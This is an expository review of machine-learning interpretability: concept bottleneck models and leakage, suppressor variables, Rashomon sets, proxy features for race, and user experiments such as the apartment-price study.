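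People's expectations about a feature can also be wrong about what happens "if everything else stays the same", because they usually come from the overall pattern, in which everything else varies too. In the formula for children's ages that Bertsimas and colleagues discussed, the weight term has a minus sign because, among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. A developer who knows that older children are generally heavier might wrongly insist on a plus sign. The best formula under that constraint drops weight and uses 1.27 × height, which raises the average squared error by about two-thirds.

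### Intuitive and causal

Critics of machine learning often object that it relies on mere correlation, and say that decisions should rest on causes. Selbst and Barocas thought these critics actually object to correlations that don't fit a familiar causal story, and would be no happier with a cause that was equally strange.

The causes of human behaviour are often strange. Mood, sleep and food may all affect what someone does on a given day, and a careful experiment can reveal an effect as odd as anything in a lender's records. An assessor who learned that the effect was causal would know it was real but might still find it baffling.

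A familiar story about a feature may also be false. People readily make up explanations for why two things go together, and an explanation can be satisfying without anyone having checked it. Even when the link is real and makes sense, the feature may not cause the outcome. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a swollen knee, which may be a good sign of severe arthritis, although making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis. A model that only has to grade the disease can still use the swelling, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which causes which.

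Selbst and Barocas saw only one advantage in models built on causal mechanisms, which is that their predictions are more reliable. This matters considerably to anyone worried about validity. If debt causes default, the relationship is more likely to hold when the lender changes where it advertises. But people need experiments or other evidence to establish a cause, and a link that makes sense is at most a hint about where to look.

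Premises 2 and 3 are therefore consistent only if "why" refers to a plausible reason for a rule, not necessarily the true one. Intuitive features often supply a plausible reason, but it is only a hypothesis about the true one.

### Features that suit the modeller

Researchers often praise interpretable features without defining them. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that used the term or a similar one, and only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure. Their own taxonomy drew on work with users in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring.

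Developers and decision-makers want different things from features. A developer wants features to be predictive and "model-ready", meaning in the format that gives the most accurate predictions. That often requires turning categories into a series of true-or-false entries, filling in missing values, or rescaling each numeric feature so that its values average zero. Each of these steps can make a feature harder for others to use.

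| What suits the model | What suits the person deciding |
|---|---|
| "the child has siblings: FALSE" | "the child has no siblings" |
| "gender is male: TRUE" | "gender: male" |
| ages in bands of equal width | infant, toddler, teenager |
| average heart rate | the recorded heart-rate trace |
| hours of video watched, homework attempts | "participation" |

Zytek and colleagues distinguished several properties that people tend to confuse. A feature is readable if its name uses words or codes that users know, which rules out "x12". It is human-worded if the name is also worded the way users would naturally say it. It is understandable if it refers to something in the world that users can reason about. "The logarithm of humidity" is readable, but few people can reason about it. A feature is meaningful if users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome.

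Other properties concern where a feature's value came from. A trackable feature is linked to the raw data behind it, and a simulatable one gives the user enough information to recalculate it. "Test grade over time" is trackable because it plainly comes from test grades, but it isn't simulatable because it could be the slope of a trend or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

In the taxonomy, readability, wording and understandability are all parts of a feature having a plain meaning, while "meaningful" corresponds to relevance. There is no separate category for the direction and shape of a feature's effect on the prediction. Zytek and colleagues used the missing birth dates as an example of a feature that is not meaningful, but the expert objected to the direction of the effect. The missing dates lowered the predicted risk, although a file with both parents' birth dates missing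 might well deserve a second look.

What counts as a good feature also differed between professions. The clinicians in the heart surgery project distrusted summaries and wanted the original signal, where they could spot anomalies themselves. Experts in education preferred a single feature called "participation" to many separate counts of videos and forum posts. Such a label is easy to understand, but somebody had to decide how many hours of video count as much as one homework attempt, and readers can't see that decision unless they are given the formula.

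Meeting these preferences may reduce a model's performance only slightly. In *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022), Zytek said that the team had retrained the child-welfare model using only features that met its definitions, and that the loss in performance was "almost negligible". She gave no figure, and the model was simple and already used hand-made features, so the result may not apply to other models.

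### Named concepts for images and text

Selbst and Barocas worried less about features without a plain meaning, because experts design most of the features used in areas such as credit. The problem is unavoidable with images and text. One pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, and one word means little without the words around it. A neural network trained on pixels builds its own intermediate features, and people have no word for what some of them represent.

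A concept bottleneck model puts named features in the middle of the network. Koh and colleagues built one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. It works in two steps:

1. A neural network takes in the X-ray and produces a score for each of ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.
2. A smaller model turns the ten scores into a grade of severity.

The smaller model receives only the ten scores, not the X-ray. To train the two parts, developers need images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the outcome, but they can then use the trained parts on new images without labels.

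The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the best versions had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tested the bottleneck on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The best version misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

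A person can correct a concept's score and see how the result changes, whereas an ordinary network has no comparable scores to correct. Suppose the smaller model adds 2 × narrowing and 1 × spurs, and the network has given a patient 0.8 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs, for a total of 2.5. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, and the total falls to 1.6. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections to some of the concepts, accuracy improved substantially.

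Their actual knee model was less readable than this example because its second step was itself a small neural network. A radiologist could change a score and get a new grade, but could not calculate the grade by hand. The bird model did use a weighted sum. In both models, the step from pixels to concepts remained a black box. An assessor can read such a model only from the concepts onward, and has to trust that the score named "bone spurs" measures bone spurs.

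### Scores that carry more than their names

That reliance can be misplaced even when the scores look accurate. Suppose most severe cases come from one hospital, whose machine leaves a faint mark on its images. The network might give spurs a score of 0.9 when the mark is present and 0.7 when it is absent. A test of concept accuracy would count both scores as correct, because both indicate a spur. But the smaller model can use the difference between them to identify images from that hospital.

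Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage makes scores harder to correct as well as harder to read. A radiologist who changes a score from 0.7 to 1 to confirm a spur also unknowingly alters a hidden signal about the hospital.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for leakage. The test starts with the concepts least related to the outcome and checks whether the model's scores for them predict the outcome better than their true values do. A standard concept bottleneck model had a leakage score of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, when predicting the recorded gender of celebrities from photographs, and 0.10 on birds. People had labelled the concepts in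 both cases, so human labels do not prevent leakage.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a standard dataset with 100 categories. This happened because both steps in the models were linear, and two linear steps in a row amount to one. If the best overall multiplier is 6, training sets the second step to 2 when the first multiplies by 3, and to 1.5 when the first multiplies by 4. The choice of concepts affects only the first step, so the second can compensate for it. When Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear layer to the first step, the second could no longer do this, and accuracy did depend on whether the concepts suited the images.

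Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and train the model again. If it still predicts well, it must be using information other than the labelled concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a second one, and found strong leakage in LF-CBM, one of the linear models that Tapli and colleagues had criticised, but no sign of it in the new model the paper proposed. Results vary with the data and the measure, however. Debole and colleagues found a great deal of leakage in LF-CBM on celebrity faces and almost none on birds.

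A model can also score well on leakage when its concepts explain nothing about its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more each concept score revealed about the outcome than the concept's true value did. One design scored almost zero because it predicted the outcome from the image and not from its concepts.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every concept score to yes or no, so that 0.9 and 0.7 both become "yes". *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that finely graded scores leak more, but that models with yes-or-no concepts often predict less accurately and are harder to train. It also found that concept scores consistently relied too little on the right part of the picture. For example, a score for wing colour may be correct and still depend heavily on something other than the wing.

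*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accuracy can fall substantially when a model has to rely on its listed concepts alone. That is a reason to tolerate leakage if the aim is good prediction. But for someone assessing a decision, leakage means that part of its basis doesn't correspond to any named concept.

### Names that language models supply

Paying people to label thousands of images with dozens of concepts is expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to propose the concepts, label the images, or both. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) was an early example. Its language model described a water buffalo as having a large head with short, curved horns, but also as the "heaviest living species of bovid", which a photograph can't show. The study reported that its concepts were largely coherent and factual, but a network can't necessarily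 detect a factual concept in a photograph.

For text, the concepts can be questions, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) describes models that use the answers as features. A language model generates the questions, and a logistic regression combines the answers. The result is similar to a scorecard, except that a reader has to check the answers against the notes.

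Debole and colleagues compared labels from models that handle both images and text with labels from human annotators. On birds, 97% of the concepts that the best model marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On celebrity faces, both figures for the best model were under 70%. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, they were about 30%, perhaps because the models' training data contained nothing similar.

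The models often predicted the outcome well even when they identified the concepts poorly. On the celebrity photographs, models trained on machine-made labels scored between 0.95 and 0.99 for predicting gender, where 1 is perfect, and matched or beat the model trained on human labels. They scored between 0.32 and 0.51 for identifying the concepts, while the model trained on human labels scored 0.75. A developer who checked only the predictions would have missed this problem, and the explanations would often have cited concepts that were not in the picture.

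The same trouble with names arises inside large language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers also call these units features, though nobody chose them as inputs. To name a unit, a second language model reads passages in which the unit is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the unit will be active, and more accurate predictions give the description a higher score. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) passes on the advice to treat such descriptions only as hypotheses.

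A description of what a unit responds to can be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examined a unit whose machine-written description linked it to first-person verbs about the passage of time. The passages that activated it most strongly suggested that it responded instead to verbs used with parts of the body. *DECODE* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in which a unit seems to follow a concept but stays inactive in some arbitrary cases, where a different unit is active instead. Someone who looked only at typical passages would think the unit's name was right.

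Some names also fit images that were not used to choose them. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), a unit labelled "asleep" picked out sleeping animals of different species in several such collections of images. These were the images that activated the unit most strongly, however, so they could not reveal exceptions of the kind *DECODE* describes. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tried to make names more exact by replacing free descriptions with a small structured language. The structured names were as accurate as ordinary descriptions, but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people work out what a unit responds to.

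*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead describes a model with the separation built in. Before the model produces each word, it expresses its internal state as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts, and a remainder. The unknown concepts still have no plain meaning, but because the parts are added together, a reader can calculate how much of each output came from named concepts.

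## Whether a readable model shows what its decisions rest on

People can draw false conclusions about the world from a linear model's weights, even if the model is accurate and the developer made no mistakes. A lender could have a short linear model whose features all have plain names. Anyone could work through its arithmetic and know which fact each feature records. Most people would also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that a large weight means a feature is closely related to the outcome, that a minus sign means more of it lowers the risk, and that a zero means it is irrelevant.

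### A blood test on a drifting machine

Suppose a hospital measures a substance in the blood whose level, z, equals the severity of an infection, y. The machine drifts, so on some days all its readings are too high by an amount d. Every morning the laboratory also tests a sample of pure water, which contains none of the substance, so the water reading is the drift alone. The model has two features:

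x1 = z + d (the patient's reading)

x2 = d (the water reading)

| Patient | Severity | Drift that day | Patient's reading | Water reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The water reading by itself does not help tell who is ill, since the average severity is 4 both on days with drift and on days without. The patient's reading is useful but imperfect, since it differs by only one point between B and C, although C is much sicker. The best linear model is y = x1 − x2, which is right for all four patients. The average squared error is 1.44 for the best formula that uses only the patient's reading, and 4 with only the water reading, the same as guessing the average for everyone.

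So the water reading gets a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as the weight on the patient's reading, although it is uncorrelated with severity. Someone who assumed that each weight shows how a reading relates to severity would conclude that a high water reading is a sign of health. Few people would make that mistake here, because they know what the water sample is for.

Statisticians call a feature like the water reading a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from a feature that is related. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same pair of equations in *On the interpretation of weight vectors in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers, who often took large weights to show where in the brain a process happens. A surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, a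 recording channel with almost no correlation with the task (0.04) got twice the weight of a channel with a correlation of 0.83. Both weights were positive, so a minus sign is not a reliable way to spot such features either.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the best weights for a more general case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The noise in the two features has a correlation of c, and its typical size is s1 in the informative feature and s2 in the suppressor. If the informative feature has a weight of 1, the best weight on the suppressor is −c × s1/s2. This weight cancels the part of the informative feature's noise that can be predicted from the suppressor. If the noise is equally large in both features and has a correlation of 0.5, the weight is −0.5. It is zero only when the noise in the two features is uncorrelated.

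Better training therefore won't remove the misleading weight, because the model would predict less well without it. Researchers often check whether a feature matters by scrambling its values and seeing whether accuracy falls. Wilming and colleagues showed that this check fails too, because scrambling a suppressor reduces accuracy.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the blood test the output equals the severity, so the water reading correctly gets zero. They tested this correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels carried the signal. The correlation with the true pattern was 0.44 for an ordinary model's weights and at least 0.96 for the corrected values.

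### Breakfast, body weight and diabetes

Suppressors are harder to spot when they have a familiar medical meaning. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so an accurate model has to adjust for age. If normal pressure rises with age, the model gives age a negative weight, and a doctor might conclude that aging protects against the disease.

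*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The expected reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 strongly suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but it is the expected reading for a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. For any given reading, diabetes is less likely the more carbohydrate the patient ate, so an accurate model has to count a big breakfast against the diagnosis, even though eating one does not prevent diabetes.

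They also simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rose with body-mass index, as it does in reality. They scored the features with Shapley values, a widely used method that averages how much a feature changes the prediction across different combinations of the other features. Because the other features were two measures of blood sugar, a high body-mass index appeared to lower the risk. Although body-mass index is easy to understand and obviously relevant to diabetes, an assessor who relied on intuition might reject an accurate model because of this result.

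Looking at each feature separately would avoid the error, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose half the population carries one gene, half carries another, and the two are independent. If a disease affects only people with exactly one of them, neither gene predicts the disease on its own. Martin and Haufe's method accounts for combinations, but it requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and drawing one often takes expert knowledge. The reader then has to know a good deal about the causes of diabetes before she can interpret a model of it.

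Additive models have the same weakness. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that a feature's curve can rise or fall even if the feature has no relation to the outcome. They found that a model predicting deaths from hospital records used one uninformative feature, and used another in the opposite direction to its actual relation with death. The model did not use a third feature that predicted death on its own, so a reader would have wrongly dismissed that feature.

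Some evidence suggests that the problem is often mild. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took recordings from electrodes in one patient's brain and added artificial signals of varying strength to some of the channels. Channels without an added signal sometimes got high weights, but mostly when the added signals were weak, and not when they were strong. However, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admitted that it is hard to tell which situation a given model is in. Predictions about people may well resemble the weak case, since a credit file, for example, only partly predicts who will default.

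### Features that move together

In the blood test, only one set of weights is best. But when two features are nearly equal, many sets of weights predict almost equally well. Suppose a lender scores applicants by monthly income, in thousands, and has two records of it, one from payslips and one from bank deposits.

| Weight on payslips | Weight on deposits | Score if payslips show 3.00 and deposits 3.02 | Score if payslips show 2 and deposits 3 |
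|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.02 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.96 | 0 |

The three models practically agree on the first applicant, as would any model whose two weights are modest and add up to 1. But a reader would conclude from the first model that deposits are irrelevant, from the second that payslips are, and from the third that money arriving in the bank counts against an applicant. If nearly all past borrowers resembled this applicant, the lender can't tell from its records which model is best. A few unusual borrowers may determine which one is chosen, and the sign of the weight on deposits could change when the lender retrains the model next year.

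The second applicant, who may have some side income, gets a score of 2, 3 or 0 depending on the model. So the choice of model can seriously affect people who differ from those in the records, even though it barely changes overall accuracy.

### Curves that the data do not fix

The curves of an additive model allow more of this ambiguity than single weights do. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reviews several ways in which different curves can produce the same predictions. The simplest is to raise one curve by 5 points everywhere and lower another by 5. This is fairly harmless, and developers can prevent it by making every curve average zero.

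A model's curves are harder to interpret when its features are related. Suppose nearly everyone in a lender's records started work at 20, so their years of work equal their age minus 20. A developer could add a hump at 40 to the curve for age and subtract the same hump at 20 years from the curve for work, and the predictions for these people would not change. A reader might explain the hump with a theory about middle age, although the data give no reason to prefer that curve to one without it.

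This is called concurvity, which means that a curve for one feature can be closely approximated by adding up curves for others. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated data with seven features, three of which directly determined the outcome. One of the three was almost exactly the square of a fourth feature. A model with the three correct features had a typical error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for a model that used the fourth feature instead. Repeated runs varied by about 0.01, so a developer could not have told from accuracy which model had the right features.

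Some developers penalise curves that are correlated with each other. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on a two-feature example, the correlation fell, but the curves still depended on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure. The researchers still couldn't clearly separate the two features' contributions.

### Many good models

Quite different models can describe the same data equally well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this effect after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) calls the effect ubiquitous. Researchers call the collection of models with near-best accuracy a Rashomon set.

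These sets can be large even for simple models. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained Explainable Boosting Machines on a year of bicycle rentals, using at most five features. They varied which features the model left out, how many pairs of features it combined, how detailed the curves could be, and whether the effects of temperature and wind had to run in one direction. The 92 distinct versions this produced had comparable accuracy. Some ignored the day of the week or the wind speed, and others used both. The full set is presumably much larger, since these are only the versions the researchers tried.

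*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for training additive models on ten datasets and found that the most accurate models had similar accuracy but qualitatively different curves. One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, with their race and whether they reoffended. Race had almost no effect in one model but a strong effect in another of similar accuracy. The effect of length of stay also varied, from none in one model to a large increase in predicted risk in another.

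Part of the reason is how the programs work. The standard Explainable Boosting Machine takes the features in turn, using each one to reduce the errors that remain. Chang and colleagues also built a version that always picks whichever feature reduces the error most. This version hardly ever picks race, because race has a modest effect in these data and stronger features correlated with it can reduce most of the same error. The flat curve for race therefore results largely from the order in which the program considers the features.

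The version with the flat curve was slightly more accurate than one that showed a strong effect of race. Chang and colleagues doubted that the small gain in accuracy was a good reason to believe there was no racial bias. A lender or court that wanted to look unbiased could train several models and publish the one with the flattest curve, without falsifying any numbers.

### Plain features that stand in for race or sex

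If a model leaves race out, or gives it a weight near zero, other features may still carry the same information. Chang and colleagues gave the example of a postal code that absorbs the effect of race. The reader sees the weight on postal code but can't tell from the model how much of it is due to race.

Kim's example of the employer who hires by distance from work shows why the weight can't reveal this. In two imaginary towns, half the employees live near work and half live far away. Of those who live near, 80% are white and 20% are Black, and the proportions are reversed for those who live far away. In the first town, long commutes wear people out, so they quit sooner, whatever their race. In the second, distance makes no difference, but managers treat Black employees badly, so they quit sooner wherever they live.

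| Average months in the job | White, near | Black, near | White, far | Black, far | All near | All far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town where the journey matters | 26 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Town where the managers discriminate | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 26 | 14 |

A model that uses only distance is identical in the two towns, and predicts 12 fewer months for anyone who lives far away. The explanation about tiring journeys is equally convincing in both towns, but it is false in the second. To find that out, an assessor has to compare people of the same race who live at different distances, so she needs to know their race. The law has separate tests for whether the employer may use the feature.

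Adding race or sex to the model does not make the weights easy to interpret either. Haufe and colleagues pointed out that a hiring model with a weight on such a characteristic may be exploiting it or removing its influence from other features. Suppose men and women are equally good at a job, but managers rate women 5 points too low. A model trained to predict actual performance from these ratings would learn to add 5 points for women. A reader who saw this might call the model biased and demand that the term be deleted. The model would then rank women below men who are no better at the job.

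### Fewer features, more models or expert choice

One response is to limit the model to a few features. This would remove the water reading from the blood test, but the average squared error would rise from 0 to 1.44. A short list of features can also still include a suppressor. In simulations by Haufe and colleagues, a method that sets many weights to zero still gave large weights to an area with no signal, and its weights correlated at only 0.65 with the true pattern. In their later paper, Haufe and colleagues agreed that short models help in a more modest way, because there are fewer features to investigate.

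Short models can also hide the effect of race, as the Florida data showed, and may be less accurate for small groups. The version that picked only the strongest features had about 0.5% more prediction error overall than the standard one, but 6.5% more for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so this could be chance, and the error fell for the 11 Native American defendants. But in a much larger dataset on incomes, the error rose by 5% overall and by 19% for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". Chang and colleagues therefore recommended that anyone looking for bias use models that spread the weight over many features, though such models take longer to read.

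Analysts can also report the whole set of good models instead of a single one. They can then give a range for each feature's importance, or identify features that matter more than others in every good model. *VAR* (2025) describes tools for this, including an interactive display of good decision trees and a chart in which each dot is a model and each axis is the importance of one feature. For the lender with two records of income, the set would show that the weight on payslips can vary widely while the sum of the two weights stays close to 1. The lender could then say with confidence that income matters, but not which record matters.

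This is a good way to find out what the data support, and it would expose a court that had picked the flattest curve for race. It helps an applicant less, because only one model was used to refuse her. It also doesn't help with suppressors, because every good model of the blood test subtracts the water reading.

Zhang and colleagues preferred to show experts several good models and let them choose, since experts may know which features are causes. Someone who knows how the laboratory works will accept the −1 at once. But experts can also choose the model that agrees with what they already believe. If there are 92 equally accurate models, a match between one of them and an expert's expectations is weak evidence that the expert is right. Rosenberger and colleagues instead varied the models by user, and users reported understanding them well whether or not their version was personalised. This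 suggests that the models are readable, but a reader who understands one version learns nothing from it about the other 91.

### What the weights do describe

Defenders of readable models can answer that the weights are meant to describe the model, not the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two senses in which a feature can be important. It may influence the model's output, or it may be statistically related to the outcome. A weight of −1 on the water reading correctly describes its influence. Anyone can work out from the formula that entering a water reading 2 too high will make the predicted severity 2 too low.

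This is a strong answer for premise 1, because the premise requires only that people know the rules. A refused applicant can find out exactly how many points she lost for each fact, even if the lender could have used a different model. If the basis of a decision is just the features and relationships that produced the output, a readable model shows it.

Even so, the reader has to interpret the weights together. When the machine drifts upward by 3, the patient's reading and the water reading both rise by 3, so the prediction stays the same. Someone who looked at only one weight would think that drift makes patients appear healthier (from the −1) or sicker (from the +1). The cancellation is easy to see with two features, but with twenty related ones a person could do all the arithmetic correctly and still not notice which features cancel each other.

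Despite this answer, the premise that an intuitive feature supplies the reason a rule holds (premise 3) still fails. In the town with the discriminating managers, everyone can read the rule about distance and think of a reason for it, but an assessor would learn the real reason only from the employees or their records.

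## How interpretability is measured and what tests on people have found

Researchers have tested thousands of people on tasks such as working out a model's score, noticing an absurd prediction, and deciding whether to take a model's advice, mostly in online experiments with made-up decisions. People are better at predicting what a small, visible model will do than a large or hidden one. But this has not reliably made them better at using the model, and in some experiments it made them worse.

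### Counts, tasks, results and ratings

Researchers cannot measure interpretability directly, so they measure things they hope correlate with it. The midnight scorecard, which gives points for missed payments, high debts and night-time applications, illustrates the main kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | On the midnight scorecard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count on the model | three features, a few small sums | whether the features mean anything |
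| Predict the output | "One missed payment, debts at 45%, noon: accept or refuse?" | whether the rule is sound |
| Predict the effect of a change | "What if her debts fell to 38%?" | cases unlike this one |
| Find an error | noticing that a nurse who applies after a late shift is no worse a risk | errors the researchers did not plant |
| Results in real use | fewer bad loans and fewer wrongful refusals | what caused the improvement |
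| Rating | "How well do you understand this card? Do you trust it?" | whether the feeling is deserved |

Counting a model's features is easy to do and repeat, but a card with three meaningless codes in place of its features would get the same count. Asking people to predict the output tests simulatability directly, but they can pass by doing sums. Anyone could have calculated the points on the old card that penalised people after six months at an address without knowing whether that rule was good. Asking people to find errors is closer to what an assessor does. Results in real use matter most, but they are slow to arrive. They are also hard to interpret, because a lender may change its staff training along with its model, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

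In 2017, computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations of interpretability into three levels. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) adopts this framework. At the top level, people use the model for its actual purpose, as when loan officers decide on real applications. At the middle level, people do a simplified or invented task. At the bottom level, researchers calculate a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features, without testing anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that researchers should rely on a stand-in only after checking that it matches what people can do.

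### Whether a count predicts what people can do

Slack and colleagues ran this kind of check on the number of operations a computer performs to make one prediction. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the branch has ended, and making the comparison. Reaching the end takes two more. A case that passes through five questions therefore takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32. The same tree can be easy to follow for one applicant and laborious for another, and a count of the whole tree would not show this difference.

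The study recruited 1,000 people and gave them decision trees, logistic regressions or small neural networks. The data were invented, with two to five features, so nobody could get the answer from background knowledge. Each person worked through the model on a given case, with a worksheet for the arithmetic in the regressions and networks. They then had to say what the model would do after a small change to the case, without a new worksheet.

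As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. They did better with decision trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, and could not manage the largest networks. These results support using the number of operations to measure interpretability, at least in the sense of a person's ability to run the model.

Isaac Lage and colleagues had got a different result in six studies with 900 people. Slack and colleagues report that these studies used decision sets, or collections of if-then rules, and varied their length, the number of intermediate ideas in them and how often conditions were repeated. More complex rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that people can reread a rule until they get it right, whereas an early mistake in a long calculation makes all the later steps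 wrong. If so, a count may predict people's effort better than their understanding.

### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

Running a model correctly is useful mainly as a step towards using it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which later researchers have often used as a reference, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it leads to better use. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

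Everyone had to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. One version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One version of the model predicted an apartment's price from its number of bathrooms and square footage. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicted $1,015,000, which the screen showed as $1.0 million. The other version kept the same weights for these two features and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each version explained 82% of the variation in prices. For each version, some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, which made four groups. The first two experiments also had a fifth group that saw no model.

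With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, so any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones in three steps:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
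2. See the prediction and say how likely it is to be right.
3. Estimate what the apartment actually sold for.

The gap between a person's guess in step 1 and the model's prediction measures how well she can simulate the model, and the gap between her estimate in step 3 and the prediction measures how closely she follows it. For ordinary apartments, following the model closely is good because it was more accurate than the people.

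The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overprices a small apartment with too many bathrooms. It valued a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million (or $1.10 million with eight features), but the apartment had sold for $649,000. It valued an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment at about $1.5 million. People did well to depart from the prediction in both cases.

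The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. The top row compares two visible features with the other three versions, the middle row compares two visible features with eight hidden ones, and the bottom row compares visible with hidden weights.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4, no warning | Experiment 4, with warning |
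|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's output | 0.9 better | 1.0 better | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Following it on ordinary apartments | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | not tested | not tested |
| Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse | no clear difference | 0.4 worse | no clear difference |

Seeing the small model's weights had a large effect on how well people guessed its output. A gap of 0.9 means that a typical person who saw them guessed better than roughly four in five of the others. But these people did not follow the model any more closely, and the differences in the middle row are all below 0.1. This was true in the first experiment even though they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

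People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its absurd price for the three-bathroom trap apartment than people who did not. On the two-bathroom trap apartment, they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, but they estimated the price less accurately. People with no model estimated that apartment's price better than any group that had one, although they did much worse on ordinary apartments.

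People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its output, strayed furthest from good predictions and made the largest errors in price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in the first two experiments.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results changed little.

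In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and could revise them afterwards. This allowed the researchers to measure the weight that people gave to its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |prediction − initial estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes her estimate to $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Again there was no significant difference between two visible features and eight hidden ones. The harm from visible weights on the trap apartments disappeared.

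That suggested two explanations for the earlier harm. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In step 1, people who could see the weights had guessed the model's inflated price, while people who couldn't see them had guessed something lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. The other was information overload. People looking at a display full of weights and sums may not have noticed that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. Those who had priced it themselves beforehand were more likely to have noticed.

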